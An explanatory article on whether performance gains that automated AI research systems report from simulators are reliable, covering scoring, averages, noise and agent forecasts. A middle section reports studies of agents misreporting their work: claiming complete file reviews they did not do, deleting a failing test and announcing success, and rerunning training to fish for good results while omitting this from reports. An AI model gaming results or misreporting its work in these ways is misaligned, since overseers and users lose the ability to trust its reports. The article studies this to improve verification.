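# The reliability of simulator gains reported by automated research systems

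## How does an automated research system arrive at a reported gain?

An automated research system is a program in which language models propose designs, test them and use the results to propose better ones, with little human help. Since 2025, several research groups have applied such programs to computer systems, meaning the caches, schedulers, networks and databases that determine how fast and cheaply other software runs. A successful run produces a reported gain, usually the percentage by which the new design beats an old one. In most cases the gain comes from a simulator, which is software that predicts how a design would perform on a given workload without anyone building or deploying it. A workload is the work a system receives in a test, often a recording of real use.

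### Why systems researchers simulate

Much of systems research aims to improve performance, which means doing the same work in less time or with less hardware or money. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, looked briefly through five leading venues for systems, networking and database research and found that over a third of the papers had a performance-optimising algorithm as their core contribution. Such algorithms can be quite small. A cache, for example, is a fast memory that holds copies of data a program is likely to need again. When it fills up, a rule called the replacement policy determines which data to remove. A better rule means fewer slow accesses to main memory.

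Testing a new rule on a real system takes a lot of time or money. *The Championship Simulator* (Gober, Chacon and colleagues, 2022) points out that a processor design can take years to reach silicon, and that nobody can manufacture dozens of chips just to compare them. Software is easier to change but still slow to test. *AI-Driven Research for Databases* (Cheng, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports that PostgreSQL, a widely used database, takes three minutes to recompile after a change to its cache policy, thirty to load a standard benchmark and thirty more to run it. At over an hour per attempt, a search with hundreds of attempts would take weeks.

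Simulators differ in where their input comes from and how they advance time. A trace-driven simulator replays a recording of what a program did. ChampSim, the processor simulator that Gober and colleagues describe, reads a file listing each instruction with its address, its branching behaviour, and the registers and memory locations it touched. Replay is fast and easy to reproduce but somewhat less accurate, particularly in modelling how the operating system interacts with the program. A cycle-level simulator advances a model of the hardware one clock tick at a time and computes what every part does in that tick. A discrete-event simulator keeps a list of coming events, such as the arrival of a network packet, and jumps from one to the next. A trace-driven simulator can advance time in either way. ChampSim, for example, feeds its traces through a cycle-level model.

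Every simulator leaves something out. When a real processor guesses a branch wrong, it starts executing instructions it should not. ChampSim's traces contain no such instructions, so the simulator adds a fixed delay for each wrong guess.

### The loop, with a cache as the example

*Barbarians at the Gate*, from a group at Berkeley, calls its version of automated research AI-Driven Research for Systems (ADRS). The best-known ADRS program is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, partly because it found a scheduling policy that raised utilisation across Google's machines by 0.7%. OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve are open-source programs of the same kind. A person still chooses the problem, the workloads and the baseline (the existing design to beat), and usually builds the program that does the scoring. The ADRS program takes over the designing and testing. The 31 doctoral students surveyed by the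 group estimated that these two tasks take a little over 40% of their research time.

For example, *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) connected AlphaEvolve to the ChampSim simulator to search for new cache replacement policies.

A round begins with a prompt. In this system, a program instructed the language model to act as an expert computer architect, explained that the code provided simulated a processor, and requested the best possible policy. The policy's own records were limited to 48 kilobytes, and the prompt included a warning that exceeding the limit would mean disqualification. The program also added earlier policies and notes from the literature, choosing some parts of the prompt at random so that the model would not keep producing the same idea.

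The model returns a candidate, which here is a piece of C++ code. A ChampSim replacement policy has separate functions to set up its records, choose which cache block to evict when the cache is full, update the records after an access, and print statistics at the end. The rest of the simulated processor stays the same, so any change in speed should come from the policy. Gupta and colleagues first tried simple policies as starting code, but the simulations were too slow for a search that began with a weak policy, so they settled on Mockingjay, the strongest published one.

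Next the evaluator runs the candidate and returns a score. In this case it compiles ChampSim with the new code, replays a set of traces and measures instructions per cycle (IPC), the usual measure of processor speed in this kind of simulator. Replaying a trace of a billion instructions can take more than 12 hours, so Gupta and colleagues scored candidates on runs of 100 million instructions and kept the long runs for later validation. Some of the short-run results did not carry over to the long runs.

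The program stores each candidate with its score, and a selector picks which ones go into the next prompt. Picking only the top scorers tends to fill the store with near-copies of one design, so these systems also preserve variety. AlphaEvolve keeps several populations that evolve separately and an archive of good candidates of different types, such as long and short programs. The loop repeats until the budget runs out or a researcher is satisfied.

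The score therefore determines which designs the model builds on and later becomes the reported result. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about simulators in particular. When a person designs a cache by hand and then simulates it, an error in the simulator misstates the value of a finished design. Inside the loop, the same error can also steer hundreds of later candidates towards whatever it rewards.

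### From scores to a percentage

Suppose the search has produced a candidate and there are three workloads to test it on. Candidates are usually compared with LRU ("least recently used"), a simple policy that throws out whatever has gone unused the longest. The candidate's speedup on a workload is its IPC divided by LRU's, so 1.10 means 10% faster. The invented figures below also include an older published policy.

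| Workload | IPC, LRU | IPC, older policy | IPC, candidate | Speedup of older policy over LRU | Speedup of candidate over LRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| C | 2.00 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Geometric mean | | | | 1.016 | 1.025 |

The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. The candidate's geometric mean is the cube root of 1.10 × 1.00 × 0.98, or 1.025, which a paper would report as a 2.5% gain over LRU. The Cache Replacement Championship, a design contest last held in 2017, ranked its single-core entries by this kind of average, and Gupta and colleagues adopted the rule.

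The size of the gain depends on the baseline. The candidate gains 2.5% over LRU, but only about 0.9% (1.025 / 1.016 ≈ 1.009) over the older policy it is supposed to replace. All of that 0.9% comes from workload A. The candidate is slightly worse than the older policy on B and equal to it on C.

The reported gain also depends on the choice of average. According to the University of Utah's *Lecture* on performance metrics, a geometric mean of IPCs counts every program equally but does not represent the running time of any real workload. If each of the three workloads ran for the same number of cycles, the candidate would complete only 0.3% more instructions than LRU, whereas the three together would run 5.2% faster if each ran for the same number of instructions. Architects have argued about which average to use for forty years. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) cites a 1986 paper on the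 question and a more recent one by Eeckhout whose title rejects the geometric mean in favor of a harmonic mean. The choice can determine whether a 1% gain appears at all, though it matters little for a gain of 50%.

### The results that made the method known

The Berkeley group published its first case studies in October 2025, covering 11 tasks that different students had run with different settings. In December, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made a more uniform comparison, running three frameworks on ten tasks with two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. It capped each search at 100 rounds and ran it three times. Most searches took a few hours, and none cost more than about $30. On one task, moving data cheaply between clouds, the search failed to beat the published design. Three of the other results illustrate the kinds of numbers the method produces.

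The most quoted gain comes from a load balancer that runs 13 times faster than its baseline. It serves mixture-of-experts models, which are language models made of many sub-networks ("experts") spread over several GPUs. Some experts receive far more traffic than others, so an algorithm must keep copying and rearranging them to stop any one GPU from falling behind. The search started from DeepSeek's open-source code, which took 693 milliseconds per rearrangement. The baseline was a private implementation from an unnamed frontier lab, which took 19.5 milliseconds. The evolved program took 1.51 milliseconds and balanced the load about as well. Its speed came mainly from replacing a slow loop with array operations that assign experts to GPUs in a zigzag order.

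Its evaluator used a 168-line simulator of an inference engine to measure the quality of the balance, but measured running time by timing real code. The thirteenfold speedup applies only to the rearranging step, so it indicates little about how much sooner a user would get an answer. The reported speedup has also varied. In October Cheng and colleagues reported a fivefold speedup in the text and a twofold one in their summary table, for what appears to be the same task.

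A second result concerns spot instances, spare cloud machines that providers sell at 60% to 90% below the normal price and can take back at any moment. A job with a deadline needs a policy for when to use them, when to pay full price and when to wait. The baseline was Uniform Progress, the policy from an award-winning 2024 paper. The best evolved policy saved 6% more than the baseline on average across the recorded traces, and up to 35% more on a single trace. Both savings figures come from the simulator used in the 2024 paper. In the introduction to the December paper, the result appears only as "35% lower cloud costs", which a reader could easily take for the average.

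The third is a scheduler for database transactions. Transactions that touch the same data can conflict, and a good ordering shortens the makespan, the total time to finish them all. The baseline, Shortest Makespan First, builds its schedule in one pass, never revises it, and must run in time proportional to the number of transactions. Under those rules the search only rediscovered the baseline, which the researchers say was probably because the model had read about it in training. They then lifted the rules and let candidates rearrange a whole batch in advance. The best one cut the makespan by 60% (the October figure was 34%). This too is a simulator result, from a model in which every operation takes exactly one unit of time. The comparison also slightly favors the new scheduler, because the baseline was designed under restrictions that no longer applied. Some of the 60% may come simply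 from seeing the whole batch, and there was no published algorithm for that version of the problem to compare against.

These tasks have since been used to evaluate the research systems. *ScientistOne* (2026) uses five of them as a benchmark with a leaderboard, and *AIChilles* (2026) cites best scores from a newer framework, AdaEvolve, that are 12% to 60% above those of human designs on four systems tasks.

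### Is a performance gain easy to check?

Cheng and colleagues argue that this field in particular should suit AI. The common method is to generate many answers and keep those that pass a check, so it can only be as good as the check. In many fields that is a serious obstacle. According to SIGOPS's *Let the Barbarians In*, the blog version of the December paper, judging whether an essay is well written or a program is free of bugs can be as hard as writing it.

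Performance problems look easier, for four reasons. One can run the system on representative workloads and see whether it beats the baseline. A faster algorithm normally does not change the system's behaviour, and if there is doubt, a simple test is often enough, such as checking whether a router forwarded every packet. The code that changes is usually short enough for a person to read. Each test in a simulator uses so few resources that even a wasteful search is practical.

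The first and last of these reasons are in tension. The first is strong when the test runs on a real system. If a database answers more queries per second on representative work, it has improved, whatever the merits of the idea behind the change. When a simulator replaces the database, the same procedure checks only a prediction of how the database would perform. Tests use few resources mostly because they run on simulators, but the argument's robustness comes from real systems, so a candidate tested only in a simulator lacks it.

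Cheng and colleagues write that building simulators for complex systems that are "not only inexpensive but also faithful is far from trivial", and they leave the problem to future research. They expect the method to work when the change is confined to one component, an evaluator can reliably rank two candidates, and evaluation is quick. Compressing the weights of a neural network did not meet the last condition, because a cycle of the search could take more than 12 hours of GPU work.

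Their later work on databases shows the difficulty in practice. The first simulator of PostgreSQL's cache copied the database's internal structures closely but left out the progress of ongoing table scans, which another component tracks. The best published policy depends on that information, so the search could not find anything like it. Looser versions instead allowed candidates to do things that are unrealistic in the real database, such as looking through the entire cache before each eviction.

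The argument about correct behaviour is also incomplete for hardware designs, because ChampSim can give a policy more information about the simulated processor than a real chip might be able to provide. Gober and colleagues allow this deliberately and leave researchers and reviewers to judge whether a design can be built. An IPC score doesn't measure this, so Gupta and colleagues had to inspect their final policies by hand.

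### A scale for how far a gain has been checked

To evaluate accurately with limited resources, the Berkeley group recommends a cascade that starts with a rough cost model, moves through simulators of increasing detail, and ends with the real system. These stages also provide a scale for sorting reported gains by how they were evaluated.

| Level | What somebody has done | What could still be wrong |
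|---|---|---|
| Predicted only | Estimated the gain without running the design | Anything, including whether the design runs |
| Measured once | Scored the design a single time, usually during the search | The score may be noise or luck |
| Repeated | Scored it several times, varying things that should not matter | The gain may exist only on these workloads |
| Measured on held-out workloads | Scored it on workloads that the search never used | The simulator may be wrong on all of them |
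| Confirmed in a more detailed simulator | Found the gain again in a simulator that models more of the system | Both simulators may omit the same thing |
| Confirmed on a real machine | Run the design in an actual system and found the gain there | Other machines and other workloads may differ |

Repeating a simulation is different from repeating the search that produced the program. Many simulators are deterministic and return the same score for the same input every time, so rerunning one adds no information unless something varies, such as a random seed. In the Berkeley group's network task, data flows start at random moments within a ten-millisecond window, and identical code can score differently from run to run. The December paper ran the search three times per task. Each run produced a new program, so the spread in scores shows how reliable the search is, but not how precisely the winning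 program's score is known.

A gain counts as verified once somebody has measured it again under conditions that the search did not use, with an evaluator that the design agent could not change. A result on held-out workloads can meet that standard, but a high score from the search itself cannot.

On this scale, the transaction scheduler's 60% ranks as a simulator measurement on a single set of five traces. The spot-instance result ranks somewhat higher because its search used only 30% of the traces, although the final average covers the full set and so seems to include that 30%.

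A result also does not have to pass through the levels in order. Cheng and colleagues evolved a cache policy in their improved simulator, then built it into PostgreSQL and averaged three runs for each measurement. The database found the data it needed in the cache up to 19.8% more often than with the best earlier policy. This confirms the gain on a real machine, but the search had trained on some of the queries in the same benchmark, so it is still unclear whether the gain would hold for new workloads.

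## Can agents tell how well a design performs before it has been measured?

The lowest level of that scale is a gain that was predicted but not measured. How useful such a number is depends on how well the predictor can judge a design without running it. Human architects constantly estimate on paper how a cache or a network will behave, and simulate only the ideas that look promising. An agent, meaning a language model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself, can also make estimates, but they are useful only if they tend to be right.

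In *ArchEval v0.5*, Wang, Wan and colleagues at Harvard and MIT (2026) gave four agents the same 20 design tasks with different amounts of access to a simulator. In the setting with no access, each agent also had to forecast its design's score.

### Twenty tasks, with and without a simulator

Six of the tasks concern the processor core (branch prediction, caches, prefetching) and run in ChampSim. Six more concern whole systems, using gem5 for cache configurations and ASTRA-sim for how chips exchange data while training a neural network together. Four involve neural network accelerators, simulated in SCALE-Sim and Timeloop. Two tasks on main memory use DRAMSys and Ramulator, and two on chips that compute inside memory use MNSIM.

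Every task has a baseline, such as LRU for cache replacement. A score is the design's result divided by the baseline's, or the inverse for quantities such as cycle counts, where lower is better. Every official score comes from a simulator that the agent cannot edit. Designs must also stay within hard limits on quantities such as chip area and storage, which a program checks.

With the full harness, the agent edits one or a few prepared files, submits a design, sees the measured result and tries again, much as in the search loop described earlier. In the simulator-code setting, it receives the simulator's source code but has to build its own way of running experiments. In the agent-only setting, it has no simulator, only a description of the task, the hardware limits and some fixed evidence about the workload, such as summaries or samples of traces. It must use these to write a performance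 model (a small program that estimates how a design would perform), compare several candidates with it, and submit one along with a forecast. In the two harder settings, an agent may retry after a failure, such as code that does not compile, but the first valid official measurement ends the session.

One run with the full harness shows what the feedback contributes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's coding tool Codex, had to speed up an AllReduce, an operation that leaves every chip with the combined data from all of them, on eight chips connected in a ring. The starting algorithm took 15,775 cycles. The agent then tried halving-doubling, which needs fewer steps. After the agent fixed a crash, the new algorithm took 64,772 cycles, about four times as many, because its messages travel long distances around the ring and the traffic outweighed the saved steps. The agent needed only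 two submissions to find out that its guess was wrong. It then returned to the original algorithm, split the data into smaller pieces that could overlap, and reached 10,188 cycles, 35% fewer than at the start.

### How scores change without feedback

The table gives the geometric mean of each agent's scores over its valid designs. The percentage in brackets is the win rate, the share of all 20 tasks on which the agent beat the baseline, with invalid designs counting as losses.

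| Agent | Full harness | Simulator code | No simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.74 (85%) | 1.88 (95%) | 1.21 (65%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.68 (85%) | 1.90 (85%) | 0.61 (25%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.75 (85%) | 1.32 (60%) | 0.72 (35%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.00 (60%) | 0.73 (35%) | 0.45 (30%) |

Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, matches GPT-5.5 when both have the full harness. Without the simulator, GPT-5.5 still beats the baseline on most tasks, while Gemma falls below it on most. Repeated measurement seems to make up for much of a model's poor judgement, so a high score from a search loop is weak evidence of how well the model understands the hardware.

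For agents working without a simulator, the geometric mean makes the typical design look worse than it was, because a few very slow designs pulled it down. The median score is 0.99 for Gemma and 0.90 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so many of their designs came close to the baseline. In one of Flash-Lite's runs, a design for exchanging data among chips took 218,500 cycles against the baseline's 5,240, a score of about 0.02.

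Two agents scored higher with only the simulator's code than with the full harness. For GPT-5.5, most of the difference comes from a single task on a compute-in-memory chip. With the full harness, its larger designs exceeded the area limit, and it finished level with the baseline at 1.00. With only the source code, it wrote its own script, tried many configurations locally and scored 18.75. If it had scored 1.00 on that task, its source-code average would have been about 1.6 instead of 1.88. Its median is 1.30 in both settings.

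The other agents used the code less. Gemini 3.5 Flash ran the simulator before its first submission in 60% of its tasks, Gemma in 30% and Flash-Lite in 15%. Their average scores in this setting follow the same order.

### How far off the forecasts were

When the agents had no simulator, they had to state the score they expected and how uncertain they were, but some did not do so on every task.

| Agent | Tasks with a forecast | Median error | Measured result inside the agent's own range | Forecasts that were too optimistic |
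|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 of 20 | 93% | 15% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 of 20 | 81% | 22% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16 of 20 | 99% | 12% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 17 of 20 | 96% | 0% | 82% |

Readers could learn little about these errors from the ranges. The percentages imply that about seven of the 62 ranges contained the measured value. An agent that recognized its own uncertainty would have given wider ranges, which would have contained the measured value more often.

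An error of 90% or more can also understate how wrong a forecast was, because when a forecast is too low, its error relative to the true value can never exceed 100%. Flash-Lite predicted that its slow data-exchange design would take 25,800 cycles. The design took more than eight times as long, but the error on this measure is only 88%.

Of the 80 designs submitted without feedback, 56 ran successfully and stayed within the limits. Wang and colleagues report that 31 of these lost to the baseline, and that the agent had predicted a gain for 19 of those 31. However, the reported win rates add up to 31 wins, which would leave only 25 losses. Wang and colleagues may have swapped the two numbers, or counted some designs that broke a limit as wins. Either way, roughly half of the working designs were worse than the baseline.

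GPT-5.5's memory-controller design is one of the 19. A memory controller sets the order of requests to main memory. The aim was to raise bandwidth, measured in gigabytes per second.

| | Baseline | GPT-5.5's design | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's forecast | 38.6 | 41.8 | +8% |
| Simulator's measurement | 72.5 | 62.9 | −13% |

The agent underestimated the speed of both the design and the baseline. The design ran 1.5 times as fast as predicted, but the baseline ran almost 1.9 times as fast as predicted, so the predicted 8% gain became a loss. If the agent's model had underestimated both by the same factor, the gain would have remained 8%. The model treated memory traffic as a simple queue and left out some aspect of the controller's behavior that affected one design more than the other.

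### Can they at least rank the candidates?

An architect can still use a model whose estimates are all too low if it ranks designs correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore simulated the candidates each agent had saved and compared the predicted and measured rankings using Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings.

Tau is the number of candidate pairs on which the agent's model and the simulator agree about which is better, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. If the simulator ranks three designs A, B, C and the model ranks them A, C, B, they agree on A against B and on A against C but disagree on B against C, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. Identical rankings give +1, reversed rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0.

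GPT-5.5 wrote a working performance model on 18 of the 20 tasks, and its median tau was +0.20. Gemma wrote 13 working models, with a median tau of +0.13. The two Gemini agents wrote five in total, too few to give a median.

Wang and colleagues also calculated a modelling pass rate. To pass a task, an agent had to write a model that ran and responded to changes in the design, save at least three candidates that the simulator could measure, and reach a tau of 0.6 or more. GPT-5.5 passed three of the 20 tasks (15%), Gemma passed one, and the Gemini agents passed none.

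Three passes may be hardly better than chance. With three candidates, tau can only be +1, +0.33, −0.33 or −1, so reaching 0.6 requires exactly the right order, which a random ranking produces one time in six. With four candidates, a ranking can have one pair out of order and still pass, and the odds are again one in six. If all 18 of GPT-5.5's working models had three or four measured candidates, random rankings would have produced about three passes. Some of the 18 probably had too few candidates to qualify, which would make the real record somewhat better than chance, and the median of +0.20 also suggests this.

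### Why the forecasts fail, and how far the result reaches

Some agents barely used the workload evidence they had. Five of the ASTRA-sim tasks differ only in how the chips need to exchange data. GPT-5.5 varied its choice of algorithm with the pattern, but the other three agents submitted the ring algorithm all five times. An agent that gives the same answer for every workload can be right only by chance, even if it writes an analysis first. Flash-Lite wrote a workload analysis for 94% of the relevant tasks, but its analysis drew on properties of the actual workload in only 41% of all relevant tasks. Those judgements are less certain than the simulator scores because Gemma 4 31B, one of the models under test, made them.

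GPT-5.5 also departed from known designs once, and that design did poorly too. In a cache task without a simulator, it used a hash of addresses and other context to choose which block to evict, largely ignoring how recently the program had used each block. The policy reached 0.91 of LRU's performance. Programs tend to return to data they have just used, and a nearly random choice makes little use of that pattern.

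Coding agents have a related weakness when they judge correctness by reading code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Gupta, 2026) tested ten of them on chains of 20 dependent requests from real software projects. When asked whether an implementation was correct, they were right 53% of the time. They treated a request as finished once their own tests passed, even if those tests had missed a mistake. The share of completed requests rose from 51% to 59% when the agents received a single outside message that the work was wrong and had one round to repair it.

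ArchEval's figures give a rough picture of agents in mid-2026. Each agent made one attempt per task and setting, so the difference between 1.74 and 1.75 is not meaningful. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex and the other models ran in a simpler program, so some of GPT-5.5's lead may come from Codex. The tasks are light enough that most official simulations finish within two hours, whereas industrial studies can run for months. Wang and colleagues call version 0.5 preliminary and direct readers to the project's website for later results. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may well forecast better.

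Poor forecasting also does limited damage inside a search loop, because the simulator corrects wrong guesses, as it did in the AllReduce run. The danger is greater when an agent puts a number in the final report without checking it in the simulator.

### Three ways for a reported number to be wrong

Suppose an agent reports that a design is "4% faster than the baseline". If the agent presented the 4% as an estimate and a later simulation finds a loss, the forecast was wrong. If the agent never ran the simulation but wrote as if it had, the 4% is an unmeasured claim stated as fact. If the agent did run the simulation, it may still have misreported the measurement, for example by running nearly the same design eight times and giving only the best result.

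ArchEval provides evidence only about wrong forecasts, because the researchers asked for predictions and the agents presented them as predictions. Anyone can check a forecast by running the simulator. To catch an unmeasured claim, someone has to check whether the run exists. A misreported measurement is harder to spot because the run exists, and the error is visible only when someone compares the full log with the report.

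Readers often lack the records they need to reproduce an automated research system's run. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 such systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or execution records.

### Work that agents report but did not do

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) was an early attempt to count unmeasured claims in automated research. Chen gave eight machine-learning tasks, such as loading a dataset or training a small model, to a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the only safeguard was prompts telling the model to criticise its own work, the system marked all eight tasks complete, but none had a record to support the claim. Chen then added a check after each task that looked in a log for a finished run and the expected files, and two of the eight tasks failed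 it. Chen also tested a further check, before each task ran, that the task specified what evidence it should leave. With both checks, seven tasks passed and the system blocked the eighth before it ran.

The drop from 100% to 25% to 0% is large but based on only eight tasks, and the 100% partly reflects the set-up. Logging was optional in the version that relied on prompts, so work that the agent did but failed to log would count as a false claim. The checks also cover less than the paper's motivating examples, which include a report that gives an accuracy of 94.3% when the results file contains 76.2%. The published procedure can test whether the logged value falls within an acceptable range, but it has no step that compares this value with the number in the report, so it would catch missing experiments more reliably than misquoted results.

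In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with recent models, called OverclaimBench. They asked 12 models to review every file in a collection, in five scenarios that included a security audit and a set of mathematical proofs, and repeated nearly every combination of model and scenario 20 times. The collections were small enough to fit in each model's working memory. The researchers then compared the agents' final reports with the logs of what they had opened. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as touched if the agent had seen one line that appeared in no other file.

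In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. It claimed the review was complete in 53% of these incomplete reviews, did not mention the gap in another 28%, and disclosed it in the remaining fifth or so. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and more capable models in the same family were no more likely to disclose what they had skipped.

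Agents that skipped files missed more of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, between one and four in each collection. Those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 77%, but their readers knew that there was more to check.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers required six of the models to share the work with helper agents. The models covered more files, but they failed to disclose the gap in between 83% and 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete. Agents can apparently misreport coverage as easily when passing on their helpers' work as when working alone.

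These are unmeasured claims stated as fact. In a simulator study, the equivalent would be an agent reporting that a cache policy had passed validation on 40 traces when the agent had run only 25. OverclaimBench has no simulator tasks, so it gives no rate for this. Its rates are probably higher than those in everyday use, because the researchers chose large, tedious collections after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce such claims.

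Records of real work suggest a lower rate, at least for serious cases. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study from the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) reviewed 8,600 coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one case, an agent deleted a test it could not get to work, then announced that it had converted the set of tests. The closest OverclaimBench figure, taken over all runs, is 55%. But the two numbers measure different things, because Transluce counted only severe cases, and in many of its sessions the agent may simply have finished the work.

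*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026) analyzed real sessions and classified false reports that agents later admitted were false. Some misstated what the agent had observed, and others cited evidence that did not support the conclusion, but the most common type overstated success. Users needed an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out such a report.

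### Real runs, misleading results

The clearest case of misreported measurements is in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The paper describes early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The technique to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

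Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching the improvement in the original paper. On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of that improvement, but it also slowed training down. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and left out the part of the gain that came from breaking the task's terms, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

Both agents nevertheless reported gains. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs. Training involves chance, so results vary from run to run, and with enough repeats one will look good even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model made during training). According to the logs, both agents recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing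 in its final report, and only for some of its results, while Sol left them out of its report. Owen and Bye do not say whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

The reports also made the methods sound more original than they were, describing at length mechanisms that did little and drew on existing work. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had the same problem. It got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique from the original paper, which it had probably seen in training, but its report did not mention the paper.

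InnovationEval has so far used only one target technique, so it cannot give a general rate of misreporting, but it does show a gap in checks like Chen's. The inflated results came from real training runs, so a program that looked only for a finished run and its files would have accepted them. Owen and Bye found the problem by reading the agents' work and seeing how many attempts each had made.

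## When is a small simulated gain larger than the noise?

Training a neural network involves chance, so the agents in Epoch AI's test could get high scores by luck. ChampSim usually gives the same result each time it replays a trace, so a 0.9% lead will still be 0.9% after a hundred repeats. That lead can still be misleading, because it is measured on a few traces that have to represent every program a processor might run.

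### A lead of less than 1%

In the single-core experiments of *ArchAgent*, Gupta and colleagues simulated a processor with a two-megabyte last-level cache, the final cache before main memory. They took workloads from SPEC 2006, a standard set of programs for testing processors, and kept the 19 that miss in this cache more than once per thousand instructions under the least recently used (LRU) policy, because a replacement policy can do little for a program that rarely misses.

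After 18 days the search had produced a design called Policy31. It keeps Mockingjay's central idea of predicting when the program will next use each block and evicting the one whose next use is furthest away. The search added four mechanisms, including a small counter that protects frequently used blocks and a rule that makes the cache more selective about new data when misses are common. Gupta and colleagues tested the policy with and without prefetching, in which the processor fetches data before the program needs it.

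| | Mockingjay over LRU | Policy31 over LRU | Policy31 over Mockingjay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without prefetching | 11.4% | 12.2% | 0.7% |
| With prefetching | 7.0% | 8.0% | 0.9% |

Such margins are normal in this field. New policies have typically beaten their predecessors by 1% to 3%, and the leads are shrinking. Mockingjay beat the previous best policy, Hawkeye, by 1.6% without prefetching and 1.2% with it. Leads in prefetcher design are now small too. In *ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the evolved prefetcher beat a championship winner by 0.3%.

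Small gains are worth having if they are real. A policy built into a chip affects every program on every copy of that chip, and ten successive gains of 1% would make a processor about 10% faster. But an error of half a percentage point is more than half of a 0.9% gain, and repeatedly adopting policies whose measured gains are only errors would make a processor much more complicated without making it faster.

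### An exact answer to a narrow question

Repeating a simulation adds no information about its precision if every run gives the same result. *System Performance with varying L1 Instruction and Data Cache Sizes* (2019) describes running every simulation ten times and getting, to the researchers' surprise, identical results. They removed the random number generator's seed, recompiled the simulator and still saw no change. Because the results varied so little, they concluded with 95% confidence that their averages were close to the true ones.

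In this model of a processor, Policy31 beats Mockingjay by 0.9% on these 19 traces with prefetching. That is enough under championship rules, which rank entries by this score. But the traces are only a sample of memory-intensive programs, so it is uncertain whether Policy31 would also win on others.

*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* distinguishes between using an average as a score to rank systems on a fixed set of benchmarks and using it to estimate a typical value. Only an estimate needs a margin of error. Gupta and colleagues report their two averages without one, so the 0.9% is reliable for ranking, but it remains uncertain as an estimate of a typical value.

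### Where the variation comes from

Random seeds are the easiest source of noise to measure. Running the same design with several seeds shows how much the score varies, and in a trace-driven cache simulation it often does not vary at all.

The choice of workloads usually matters more. In *Agentic Architect*, Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues (2026) ran a search much like ArchAgent's and tested the results on 213 traces. They evolved one policy, EVO-MJ, from Mockingjay and another, EVO-LRU, from LRU. The table gives each policy's single-core gains over Mockingjay, mostly calculated from the published speedups over LRU.

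| Traces | EVO-MJ | EVO-LRU |
|---|---|---|
| 58 used in the search | +0.1% | −0.9% |
| 155 held out | +0.7% | +2.3% |
| All 213 | +0.55% | +1.4% |

The rows differ only in their selection of traces, yet EVO-LRU goes from losing to winning. Much of the difference comes from 45 traces of Google's data-centre programs, on which Mockingjay does badly. Without them, Mockingjay beats EVO-LRU by about 0.7%, so a researcher who had left them out for ordinary reasons would have concluded that Mockingjay was better.

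Even a well-chosen program has to be shortened, because a full run takes too long to simulate. ArchAgent's SPEC traces come from SimPoint, a method that picks a few short stretches to represent the whole program. *Improving the Representativeness of Simulation Intervals for the Cache Memory System* (2024) compared SimPoint with full simulations and found that the ranking of the replacement policies changed in roughly half of the benchmarks. Some of those changes involved very small differences, but the leading policies also differ by very small amounts.

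Another shortcut is to run the whole program on a smaller input. For SPEC's newest suite, *SPEC CPU2026 Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that average IPC stays within 15% across input sizes, but individual programs can still change a lot. One benchmark, built on the SQLite database, runs at about the same IPC on the smaller input, but its last-level cache misses fall to 29% of their full-size rate. A new policy would have less than a third as many misses to prevent, and checking only IPC would not reveal the problem.

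Warm-up is another source of variation. A simulated cache starts empty, and a policy that learns from the program's behaviour starts untrained, so researchers run the first part of each trace without counting it. How long this should take depends on the program. ArchAgent's cache has room for 32,768 blocks of 64 bytes, so a program that misses once per thousand instructions needs about 33 million instructions to fill it. Kypriotis and colleagues allowed 50 million instructions of warm-up in the search and 200 million in the final test. In the cache task of ArchEval, Wang and colleagues used 3 million for warm-up and 7 million for measurement. Even all 10 million would not fill a cache of ArchAgent's size at that miss rate. IPC also varies more over short measurements. *Beyond Static Policies* (2026) uses intervals of 20 million instructions partly because the noise in shorter ones could hide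 small differences between configurations.

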